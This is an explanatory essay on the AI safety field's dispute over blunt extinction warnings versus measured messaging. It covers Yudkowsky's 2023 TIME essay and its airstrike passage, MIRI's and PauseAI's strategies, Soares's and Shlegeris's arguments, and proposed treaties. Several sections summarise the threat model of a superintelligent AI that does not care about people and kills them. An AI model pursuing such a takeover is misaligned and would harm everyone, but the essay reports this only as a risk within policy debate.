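# The dispute within AI safety over extinction warnings, prohibition demands and mass mobilization

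## What the argument is about

Within AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, people who think AI could cause human extinction disagree about how to tell the public and what to ask of governments. Some say that building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at essentially every intellectual task, would almost surely kill everyone, and they demand that governments prohibit it. Others describe a serious but uncertain risk and ask for steps they think achievable now, such as safety tests and public reports by AI companies. The two sides had argued for years in blog posts and forum comments before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

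Both sides mostly say what they believe. The cautious people are unsure, and the blunt people are close to certain. But each side also thinks its own message is better public relations. Those who prefer measured messaging expect it to keep officials, academics and companies listening, because they think these groups would ignore anyone who sounded unhinged. Those who prefer blunt messaging expect the public to distrust hedged language and respond to a plain statement of the case. Because each side believes its message is both honest and effective, the argument is hard to settle. People who already feel that honesty requires them to say something have little reason to find out whether saying it works.

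### Who is arguing

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Soares is its president. MIRI worked for years on alignment, the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Its leaders then lost confidence that anyone would solve the problem in time. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, they said their new top priority was public communication and policy change. They also expressed some hope that governments would agree to halt development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, for a very long time.

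PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, organizes volunteers to protest and lobby for a moratorium on frontier AI development until someone can show that advanced systems will be safe. Stop AI wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience, including blockades at OpenAI's offices. ControlAI, a campaign group that began in Britain, lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, is best known for open letters with prominent signatories.

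Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, develops safeguards that AI companies could adopt at low cost and tries to persuade the companies to do so. Open Philanthropy, funded by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has provided much of the field's money. It began supporting AI safety in 2015 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, supplied the labels that many people now use for the two sides. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris (2025) used "radicals" for people who advocate costly restrictions on AI, such as PauseAI and MIRI. He used "moderates" for people like himself, who look for cheap measures that companies might take and try to increase the companies' budget for them a little. He warned that the categories were probably misleading. One reader complained that "radical"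 implies a person has overestimated the risk, and another suggested "marginalists" and "reformers" instead.

These differences are hard to see from outside the field. In September 2026 Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* sorted the participants into factions. It put Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, together with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds the kind of system Yudkowsky wants governments to ban. The grouping is crude, but it helps explain why each side cares so much about what the other says, since a listener who sees them as one faction will judge each by the other's statements.

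### Three choices that run together

Shlegeris's labels sort people mainly by how much they ask for. He also tied moderation to working with people at AI companies, and acknowledged that he had conflated the two. A commenter on his post distinguished holding moderate beliefs from using moderate strategies. A person who wants to warn the public therefore has to decide separately how confident a claim to make, how much to demand, and whom to address and by what means.

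People in the field usually express their confidence as a P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Yudkowsky's is above 95 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, 25 percent for Amodei, and more than 10 percent for Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey by the group AI Impacts gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent.

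These figures are not directly comparable. Hubinger's covers extinction within the next decade. Amodei was speaking of things going very badly, which need not mean extinction, and set no date. The book's near-certain claim applies only if someone builds superintelligence with present methods, which its authors hope nobody will do. PauseAI keeps a public list of such estimates, with the caution that the time span is often missing, and its founder's entry shows how much the condition matters. Meindertsma puts P(doom) at 40 percent, and a note explains that the remaining 60 percent consists largely of "we can pause". If, for illustration, 50 of those 60 points stand for futures in which the world does pause, doom takes 40 of the 50 points left, and his estimate given no pause is 80 percent. He sounds far more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but the two may differ chiefly over whether politics can bring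 about a pause.

People's P(doom) does not determine how strict a policy they demand. Demands range from reporting duties, testing and liability rules to a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Hinton is moderate in his estimate of the risk, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that in October 2025 he signed a statement calling for such a prohibition until certain conditions hold. (In a question-and-answer session in June 2024, he gave his estimate as 10 to 20 percent after allowing for other people's views, and put his own unadjusted estimate above 50 percent.) *AI pause can be the best course of action*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that halting could be right even if the chance of ruin were only 5 percent. Whether it would be right also depends on what would be lost by halting and how much of the risk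 a halt would remove, neither of which is part of P(doom).

What people ask for can also differ from what they want. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10 percent and thought it unrealistic to expect adequate protection in that time. Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're not ready* that the world would pause now if it were all up to him. Since it was not, he was less sure about a partial pause, and he supported smaller steps. In the communications strategy it published on 29 May 2024, MIRI (2024) maintained that many people at more diplomatic organizations agree with MIRI in private but give the public a watered-down version of their views. That criticism does not fit Karnofsky well, because he published both what he wanted and what he was willing to support.

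MIRI is the clearest example of a group whose claim and demand are radical but whose tactics are fairly conventional. Its stated objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its main audience is policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they turn to, especially those with a background in national security. It also addresses the general public, because elected officials want to please constituents. It uses op-eds, interviews, a website and a book. MIRI decided against investing in protests or grass-roots work because it thought these did not suit its strengths and others were doing them. It also made a smaller request, asking governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", the technical and legal machinery for a halt, in case they later want one.

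PauseAI has shown the reverse combination. On 30 June 2025 it held what was then its largest protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office, but made a very small demand. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) called on the company to honor testing and transparency promises it had already made, while keeping a moratorium as the ultimate goal. Two months later the group was working through parliament, and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that 60 lawmakers had signed its open letter on the same grievance. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI's organizers write that they organize around the request for a pause, but are fundamentally building a constituency that could support any serious safety policy.

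In practice the choices affect one another. A very confident claim makes a modest demand look absurd, because a reporting rule is close to worthless if death is nearly certain. A very large demand is hard to win by quiet persuasion, because officials would be giving up a great deal for something few voters have asked for. MIRI reasons in this way when it argues that only the full message will move anyone to such drastic measures. Still, evidence on one choice does not carry over to the others. Proof that blockades annoy the public would not show whether a scientist should endorse a ban in testimony, and a finding that listeners distrust certainty would not show what someone with a P(doom) of 15 percent should ask for.

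Much of the disagreement over tactics is about the Overton window, the range of positions a person can hold in public without being dismissed out of hand. Advocates of smaller demands generally try to stay inside it to keep their credibility for when they need it. MIRI wrote that it wanted to "shatter" the window and accepted being discounted or left uninvited for a while as a result.

Both sides also worry about polarization, in which a position becomes tied to a party or group and people accept or reject it according to who else holds it. Critics of mass mobilization (recruiting large numbers of ordinary people to protest, lobby or vote on an issue) often raise this fear, and the organizers share it. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (November 2025), Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Alys Key that climate change had become politically polarized in the United States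 and that his movement had to avoid the same outcome "at all costs".

### From the 2023 statements to the autumn of 2025

For most of its history, the AI safety field played what its members call the inside game, seeking change through contact with companies, officials and experts rather than through public pressure. Some safety researchers took jobs at AI companies, and others went into government or think tanks. Social Change Lab, a research group quoted in Transformer, called this advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy".

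Large-scale public warnings began in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky responded in *TIME* magazine that a pause was too little and that governments should shut everything down. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, it said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of scientists. They could all sign because the statement gave no probability of extinction and proposed no policy, so it put extinction on the agenda without settling any of the questions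 now in dispute.

The inside game then had its most successful eighteen months. In 2023 leading companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and that October President Biden issued an executive order on AI that included transparency requirements. Britain set up a government institute, now the AI Security Institute, which hired researchers from leading companies to evaluate models, and other countries set up similar bodies based on it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a pledge to be publicly transparent about safety testing. The European Union adopted its AI Act the same year, including requirements for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) that safety advocates had championed. Researchers inside the companies also won computing power for alignment work. Critics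 suspected that companies used some of this as "safetywashing", a display of concern that lets them continue developing AI at full speed.

In 2025, governments and companies backed away from many of their earlier AI safety measures. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January. In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without the safety report it had led people to expect. Fortune asked whether government institutes in Britain or the United States had tested the model, but Google's statement did not address the question (*Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card*, 2025). Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. It published a sparse report in April. By November, the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of the AI Act.

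In August 2025 a network of super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, opened under the name Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Texas Public Radio identifies its founders as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It aimed to back candidates who favored the industry's agenda and oppose those who did not. Legislators sympathetic to a safety expert now had to consider that voting for regulation might hurt them at the next election, and the expert could bring them few votes to make up for it.

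The dispute sharpened within weeks. Shlegeris published his post on radicals and moderates on 20 August, the book came out on 16 September, and the Future of Life Institute released its superintelligence statement on 22 October. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, more than 1,000 experts and public figures had signed the statement, which called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

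People drew opposite lessons from the year's reversals. Those who wanted a movement thought the Biden order had been repealed so easily because no organized group of voters would punish the repeal. A moderate could answer that new presidents routinely undo their predecessors' work, and that tying AI safety more closely to public campaigns would only make the next reversal more likely. The record before 2025 fits both accounts. It also shows that access to policymakers alone could produce real institutions, some of which lasted. The British institute survived a change of government, and the AI Act remained law even as EU officials prepared to soften it.

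## The 2023 "shut it all down" essay and how it was received

The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which requested a six-month pause, did not want to abolish AI. They hoped for a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy existing systems while society had time to adapt. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures in its early coverage, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, also signed, but no leading company paused.

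Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter, and *TIME* published his reasons on 29 March, the day the letter came out. He wrote that a six-month moratorium was better than none and that he respected those who had signed, but he thought they had understated the danger and asked for far too little. Both sides of the later dispute have treated what happened next as a precedent.

### The argument

The letter's signers were worried about AI that could compete with humans, but Yudkowsky thought the danger would come later, when AI became smarter than humans. He thought a laboratory might pass that point without noticing. If anyone built such a system under anything like present conditions, he expected that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He thought survival was possible in principle, but that it would require precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and probably AI that did not consist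 of enormous arrays of numbers nobody can interpret.

Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people. An AI that did not care could kill people without hating them, because it could have other uses for their atoms. He compared the resulting conflict to the 11th century fighting the 21st. He also did not expect the AI to stay inside computers, since laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email them.

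He also thought six months was too short. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He argued that researchers could not learn from their failures as engineers normally do, because the first serious one would kill everyone. OpenAI's stated plan was to have a future AI work out how to align AI, which he thought should make any sensible person panic, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan. He also claimed that many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but carried on because others would continue if they quit, so people outside the industry would have to stop it.

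Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce the most powerful models, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used in training, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as better algorithms let developers do more with less. He was tempted to exempt systems trained only on biology, but said he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated the ban.

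He said little about what the world should do with the time a halt would provide. According to a footnote quoted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and Soares believe people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They think humanity should first enhance its own intelligence, then leave the problem to those smarter people. On that view, a halt of a few years would achieve very little.

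Yudkowsky wrote that he put all this so starkly because a demand that large could succeed only if policymakers understood that their own children would die if they carried on as usual. He included an email from his partner about a child losing her first tooth, and wrote of the fear that the girl would not grow up. The confidence of the essay's claim, the size of its demand and the bluntness of its language all came from one belief, so it is hard to tell which of them readers were reacting to.

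### The sentence about the airstrike

Most of the controversy came from a few lines on enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

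Yudkowsky began clarifying the essay on Twitter the day after it appeared. On 30 March he wrote that every law ultimately rests on force, and that he had stated his proposal's downside openly so that honest opponents could argue it was too great. On 31 March he denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that a coalition should be ready to destroy a rogue data center with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. The coalition should announce this well in advance, he said, because wars have started when one country misjudged what another would fight over. He also said that he did not expect any government to adopt the proposal, and that he had spent twenty years looking for alternatives and had none left.

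Yudkowsky returned to the subject three years later, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he complained that opponents still attributed to him phrases about bombing or "nuking" data centers that he had never written. He gave two further reasons for mentioning airstrikes. He wanted readers to know that this treaty, unlike some that exist only on paper, would have to be enforced, and he thought the same critics would have called him naive about enforcement if he had left the point out. He also disclosed that *TIME* had given him one day to write the piece. He had not expected it to work, and both facts are relevant when people cite the essay as a test of blunt messaging.

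The clarifications show that he did not want a nuclear first strike, but they don't address every objection from people who had read him correctly. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread about the essay, titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one participant pointed out that the strikes would fall on countries that had never signed the treaty, which goes beyond what treaty enforcement usually means. Another replied that a state that openly flouted the ban on biological weapons could expect a similar response whether or not it had signed, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first.

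A third person cited as precedents Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and of a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, neither of which led to a war. A critic answered that in both cases a nuclear power had struck a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was proposing to bomb Russia. Another forum user imagined Xi Jinping demanding that the United States dismantle OpenAI within six months or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley, and put the chance of American compliance below 1 percent. Yudkowsky conceded that threatening a non-signatory in this way would be extraordinary. His answer depends on the great powers already sharing his fear, and his essay was an attempt to persuade them.

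### At the White House and in the press

The essay came up in the White House briefing room within a day. On 30 March Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about Yudkowsky's prediction and whether she agreed that it did not sound good. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* records that she laughed and told him, "Your delivery, Peter, it's quite something". She then said that the government had a comprehensive process in place. Others in the room laughed too, and Mediaite headlined its report *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling About Slaughter*.

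As Mediaite quotes him, Doocy told the room that an expert expected everyone on Earth to die unless there was an indefinite pause in AI development. He left out Yudkowsky's condition that someone first builds a superhumanly intelligent system with present methods. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum who watched the clip compared it to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials and television hosts make light of a comet that is about to destroy the Earth. Still, a reporter had asked the White House about human extinction on camera, in wording taken from Yudkowsky rather than from the more cautious letter.

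Written coverage simplified the proposal further. Futurism wrote that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", although the means he had listed were treaties, caps on computing power and military action by states. Critics on social media called the essay a call for violence. Some argued both that such warnings would get somebody killed and that the people issuing them could not be sincere, because a sincere believer would already have resorted to violence. Yudkowsky answered in 2026 that attacking a person or a company would not help even on his own assumptions, since rivals would buy the chips and hire the staff, and that only a law that applied everywhere could stop the technology.

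Not everyone who called it violence meant this as an attack. One commenter on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, thought that state force is violence like any other and that people hide this from themselves. The commenter credited Yudkowsky for admitting what such a treaty would require.

### The argument among people who shared the worry

The sharpest early objection from inside the field was about credibility. One person argued on LessWrong, and again in the forum thread, that the proposal would fail and that its failure would make it harder to work with people who took alignment seriously but still hoped to use AI to improve the world. Another LessWrong reader asked whether a weaker step that governments would take wouldn't be better than a stronger one they would refuse, especially since the weaker step might prepare the way for the stronger one.

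Supporters replied that the field had to choose whom it wanted to please. One of them said safety advocates could either stay friendly with AI companies and speed up alignment research, or get governments to slow the companies down and accept that this would anger them. The essay served the second strategy. But the same commenter cautioned that if several years passed without a disaster, the public might conclude that the doomsayers had overreacted and pay less attention to the next warning.

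One participant looked for evidence by sending the essay to four friends with no connection to effective altruism or AI. One friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone but was willing to defer to the experts, and favored slowing development drastically. Another wanted safeguards but found the writing overwrought and thought the argument skipped some steps. The participant concluded that the friends were open to the ideas. Four friends chosen for being smart and reasonable don't represent the public, but the second friend's reaction shows that a reader can agree something should be done and still be irritated by the essay's tone.

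When another member objected that showing the essay to newcomers could turn them against effective altruism, someone replied that *TIME* had a print readership of 1.6 million and that the essay never mentioned the movement. Commenters also disagreed over whether Yudkowsky could damage everyone else's reputation. One argued that this fear had been reasonable when the press ran few stories about AI risk. By the spring of 2023, Hinton, Musk and many others were speaking about it, so readers who dismissed Yudkowsky could still listen to them.

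Others objected to the essay's demand and the confidence behind it, regardless of Yudkowsky's tone. One critic granted that accepting a much greater risk of nuclear war makes sense for someone who is 99 percent sure of doom, but called the plan "absolutely insane" if the probability is below 20 percent, as the critic believed and thought most AI experts did too. Another thought that people who know their estimate is far from those of other experts should be wary of drastic action based on it, but was less worried by recommendations to governments, because governments will also hear from the other experts.

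One LessWrong writer, who shared most of Yudkowsky's fears but not his certainty, said that even if he held Yudkowsky's beliefs, he would have asked for the same international ban but left out the essay's two most quoted sentences. He admitted that the essay's boldness had got the subject into the White House briefing room, and that he could not tell which of the bold parts were responsible.

### The one-sentence statement and the year's policies

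The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence extinction statement on 30 May 2023, two months after the essay. Yudkowsky's long, single-author essay had included a prediction, a policy and a means of enforcement, and the statement had none of these. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed the statement. They could hardly have signed Yudkowsky's essay, which called OpenAI's plan grounds for panic and said DeepMind had no plan.

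Yudkowsky himself has since referred doubtful readers to the statement, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He calls most of the signatories relative latecomers who have not grasped all the reasons to worry, but he thinks what they have publicly agreed to is enough to justify government action.

Governments had begun to act by then, though their actions cannot be traced to any plea about extinction. On 4 April President Biden met his science and technology advisers about AI. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records her telling reporters that he would discuss rights, safety and responsible innovation, and would repeat his call for a law to protect children's privacy and limit the collection of personal data. None of the measures that followed that year, from the companies' voluntary commitments to Biden's executive order, stopped a training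 run or capped its size. They were closer to what advocates of smaller demands had wanted. But the extinction statement had not asked for these policies either, so they are weak evidence of its influence.

### Two readings of the same spring

People who favor blunt messaging can point to the order of events. In March the press secretary laughed at a question about everyone dying, and in May the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a statement containing the word "extinction". On this reading, Yudkowsky took the ridicule and moved the Overton window. A proposal to bomb data centers would have made a call to treat AI as a global priority sound moderate, so cautious people could make that call without looking like extremists. One participant in the forum thread had predicted such an effect, citing the limited evidence then available from other movements. Researchers have since studied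 the question in those movements more closely.

Those who favor measured messaging can argue that the statement worked because its drafters left out everything that made the essay notorious. On this view, the statement succeeded despite the essay, whose main legacy is a phrase about bombing data centers that opponents were still using against the field in 2026.

Both accounts predict what happened, an extreme text followed by a successful moderate one, so the sequence doesn't favor either. It also had too many other possible causes. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only two weeks before the essay, and many people were seeing for the first time what such systems could do. The pause letter came out on the same day as the essay, with far more famous names attached, and may have been the main reason the subject became respectable.

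The company heads, moreover, already knew of the concern about extinction before the *TIME* essay. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) notes that such concerns, which Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had popularized in 2014, were part of the reason for founding OpenAI. That weakens the claim that the essay made the statement possible, at least for the signatories who mattered most. The essay may still have made it less embarrassing for them to announce their concern publicly alongside their competitors. Candid accounts from signatories of why they signed in May, and whether they would have signed in February, would be better evidence than the dates, though they would show only the effect on people who signed.

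The essay may also have had opposite effects on different readers. It recruited at least one advocate, John Sherman, who had worked in television and video production for decades. He said he knew nothing about AI until a couple of years before Transformer interviewed him. According to the magazine, he then came across Yudkowsky's essay, which predicted that all biological life on Earth would die. The Center for AI Safety went on to hire him as its director of public engagement, but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. He now runs GuardRail Now, a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to ordinary people, and is president of the AI Risk Network.

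His story shows that the blunt version could reach someone whom years of technical writing had not, but it doesn't show how common this was. A reader who becomes an advocate gives interviews about what changed his mind, while an official or scientist who read the same essay and decided to avoid the subject would probably never mention it.

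## The case for stating the danger bluntly and asking for a ban

The book began with more hope than the *TIME* essay, which Yudkowsky had not expected to work. Soares began meeting political staffers in the summer of 2023, and their response convinced him that people were ready to hear the full argument. He told Yudkowsky, and the two started the book in early 2024.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die. A review in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die*, divides the case into three claims: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The book therefore calls for a worldwide ban, enforced like the treaties against nuclear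 proliferation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, would forbid training any AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It would also restrict research that makes AI more capable, and require countries to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities that international inspectors monitor. If sanctions and other pressure failed, members could sabotage or destroy the hardware of a project that broke the ban, even in a country that had never joined.

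MIRI's researchers worked out a similar plan in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years. People could keep using existing models, but training would be limited to about a quarter of the computation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The researchers concede that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say that the political will for it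 does not yet exist.

Their case for a ban doesn't require readers to accept the book's near-certainty. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and that governments already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. They add that people who do not fear losing control of AI might still support a halt because of mass unemployment or misuse. Even MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement opens with a milder claim than the book's title, warning that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

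Yudkowsky also expects the public, which already dislikes AI, to find a ban more sensible than an audit. According to The Argument, he believes moderates sound insane when they say that AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies to agree to voluntary audits. If a plane had an even chance of crashing on takeoff, people would ground it first and run tests afterwards. The reviewer did not know whether Yudkowsky was right about public opinion.

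### Soares's argument for courage

Soares made the fullest case for blunt messaging about two and a half months before the book came out. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urged people to say what they believe about AI loudly and often, and singled out those who work in policy. Shlegeris complained in the comments that he could not tell which of several theses the post was defending. Soares had by then restated it as a list of claims, which amount to this argument:

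1. Many people are driven by the fear that the race to superintelligence is reckless, but talk about something else, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because they expect it to be more palatable.
2. The milder topic is often no more palatable. Listeners are often quite willing to discuss what really worries the speaker.
3. Time spent on the milder topic is lost to the main danger.
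4. The milder topic confuses listeners who are trying to understand the situation.
5. It can turn possible allies into opponents, when they would have agreed about superintelligence but dislike the proposals for dealing with lesser harms.
6. It sounds insincere, and people notice.

Soares concludes that focusing on a more palatable concern than extinction is a serious mistake. He suspects people keep making it because they confuse their own discomfort at saying something unusual with evidence that it would be badly received. When they bring up extinction, they often sound ashamed, and listeners respond accordingly.

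Most of the argument depends on the second step. If officials did stop listening at the word "extinction", a speaker who used it would lose the chance to say anything else, and would seem to lose little by talking about biological weapons instead. Soares's point about shame is plausible, since people do notice embarrassment, but it also makes this step hard to disprove. Whenever a blunt conversation goes badly, he can say that the speaker was not confident enough.

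Some evidence for the second step came from a commenter who had spent about a year at PauseAI. The commenter used to think people who joined for other reasons would come to worry about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case. But when PauseAI persuaded the organizers of an 80,000-member Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI to share its material, nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The commenter now wants extinction "front-and-centre" in everything the group does. These failures suggest that recruiting through milder topics is harder than it looks, though artists angry about copyright may have had no interest in pausing frontier AI. Another reader, a biomedicine graduate who had come to the site because of the 2023 warnings, still thought most people would respond better if advocates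 started with jobs and deepfakes.

### Courage in content and arrogance in tone

Soares used "courage" to mean naming the real problem in plain language, not being rude. He acknowledged that speakers who seem arrogant or overconfident can annoy people and cause a backlash. He thought an advocate could tell a senator what the evidence seems to show, add that the senator need not agree, offer to explain the reasons at any time, and suggest working together in the meantime where their interests overlap.

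Pressed for examples, Soares gave several statements he would count as courageous. One was that the race to superintelligence is ridiculously risky and humanity should not be running it. Another was "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He even included a statement by an AI developer that nobody should be allowed to race toward superintelligence and that ideally every AI company would be shut down, but that he is building it anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. Soares counted this statement as courageous even though he thought the developer's conduct might be a little cowardly.

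In all his bad examples, the speaker says something milder than they believe. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger says we can all agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. Someone who thinks the danger is substantial says it deserves attention even if the chance is very small, or asks companies to manage "tail risks" (unlikely extremes). Those last two statements would be honest from a speaker who thought the chance was tiny. One reader noticed that the speakers in the good examples all said what "I" think, while those in the bad ones told listeners what they ought to agree with.

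People can show this kind of courage even if their P(doom) is lower than Yudkowsky's. The first commenter on the post rejected the thesis in the book's title but strongly agreed that people should not sound ashamed. The commenter wrote that someone with a lower estimate could say just as firmly that there is a real threat to human existence and that society should be doing more about it. Soares complained that colleagues get caught up in arguing over whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent, then sound unsure when they tell an elected official that the race is reckless, even though they all believe it. Shlegeris doubted that this happened much, and thought the message suffered far more because so many people worried about AI work at AI companies.

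Shlegeris agreed that speakers should state their concerns plainly, but objected to Soares's advice to present them as obvious. He argued that listeners who don't find a claim obvious will wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are stupid, and will no longer feel free to ask why they should believe it. He tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept, such as that AI is a huge deal, and which are harder, such as that an AI might want to take our stuff. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to feign certainty or condescend. By then the two were giving similar advice about manner, but they still disagreed about how much to say and what to ask for.

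### The dinner and the book endorsements

Soares's best-known anecdote is about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest warning was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI would improve itself into a superintelligence and wipe out humanity, and thought this could begin in as little as three years. Soares reported that the other guests were surprised, and that they spoke more boldly at later meetings he attended, which seemed to him to work well.

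The official already believed in the danger and brought it up after hearing the mild version. So the story supports the third step, that a timid speaker can waste a meeting, more than it supports the claim that blunt speech persuades people. Soares could not share the details of such dinners, and some colleagues suspected officials were only telling supporters what they wanted to hear. Shlegeris thought the anecdote showed which beliefs about AI go over well with officials but had no bearing on how to express them.

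The endorsements for the book are better evidence because Soares described whom he had asked. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one declined for lack of time, which Soares thought might have been a polite way of saying they weren't interested. They also approached prominent people they could reach through a friend of a friend, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. Almost all of them thought the issue was important, and most endorsed the book.

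Others were less forthcoming. Cold emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies. Many media personalities said they did not endorse books, but invited the authors onto their shows. Most people who worked in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some officials praised the book in private. Soares had tried to keep a table of every approach, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can calculate an overall rate.

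Seven people is a small group, but five strong endorsements are hard to dismiss when they come from a profession that might have been expected to find the book's title absurd. They show that the book's bluntness did not repel all serious readers. But a reader could endorse the book without supporting the treaty, and these readers had a whole book to persuade them, while an advocate meeting an official may have less than an hour. Sitting members of Congress, the people Soares most needed, would not endorse the book publicly even when they liked it. Soares took this to mean that there was more work to do, though a moderate could argue that politicians still thought the position was dangerous to hold in public.

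### The dispute over SB 1047

The California bill SB 1047 became the test case because Soares had advised its drafters and they had not followed his advice. By his description, it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had wanted it to state that AI could cause extinction and to have real enforcement powers. He thought the early drafts had "the faintest of teeth", which legislators removed before passing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that his advice had been dead wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law.

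Soares thought the bill had failed to convey the danger. He quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who warned that regulations would leave the country "behind China in the race to lead AI innovation". J.D. Vance, now vice president, had argued that they would "entrench the tech incumbents that we actually have" and make it harder for new companies to compete. Soares concluded from these remarks that politicians saw AI as an ordinary young industry whose largest firms wanted rules to keep out rivals. He thought this was a natural inference from a bill that asked for annual reports, since anyone who really believed everyone was going to die would have asked for more.

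The quotations fit his explanation but don't establish it. As Soares gives them, both politicians were talking about regulation in general, and someone who had heard the extinction argument and rejected it could have said the same things. Soares conceded that the veto had let him and his friend each keep their original view.

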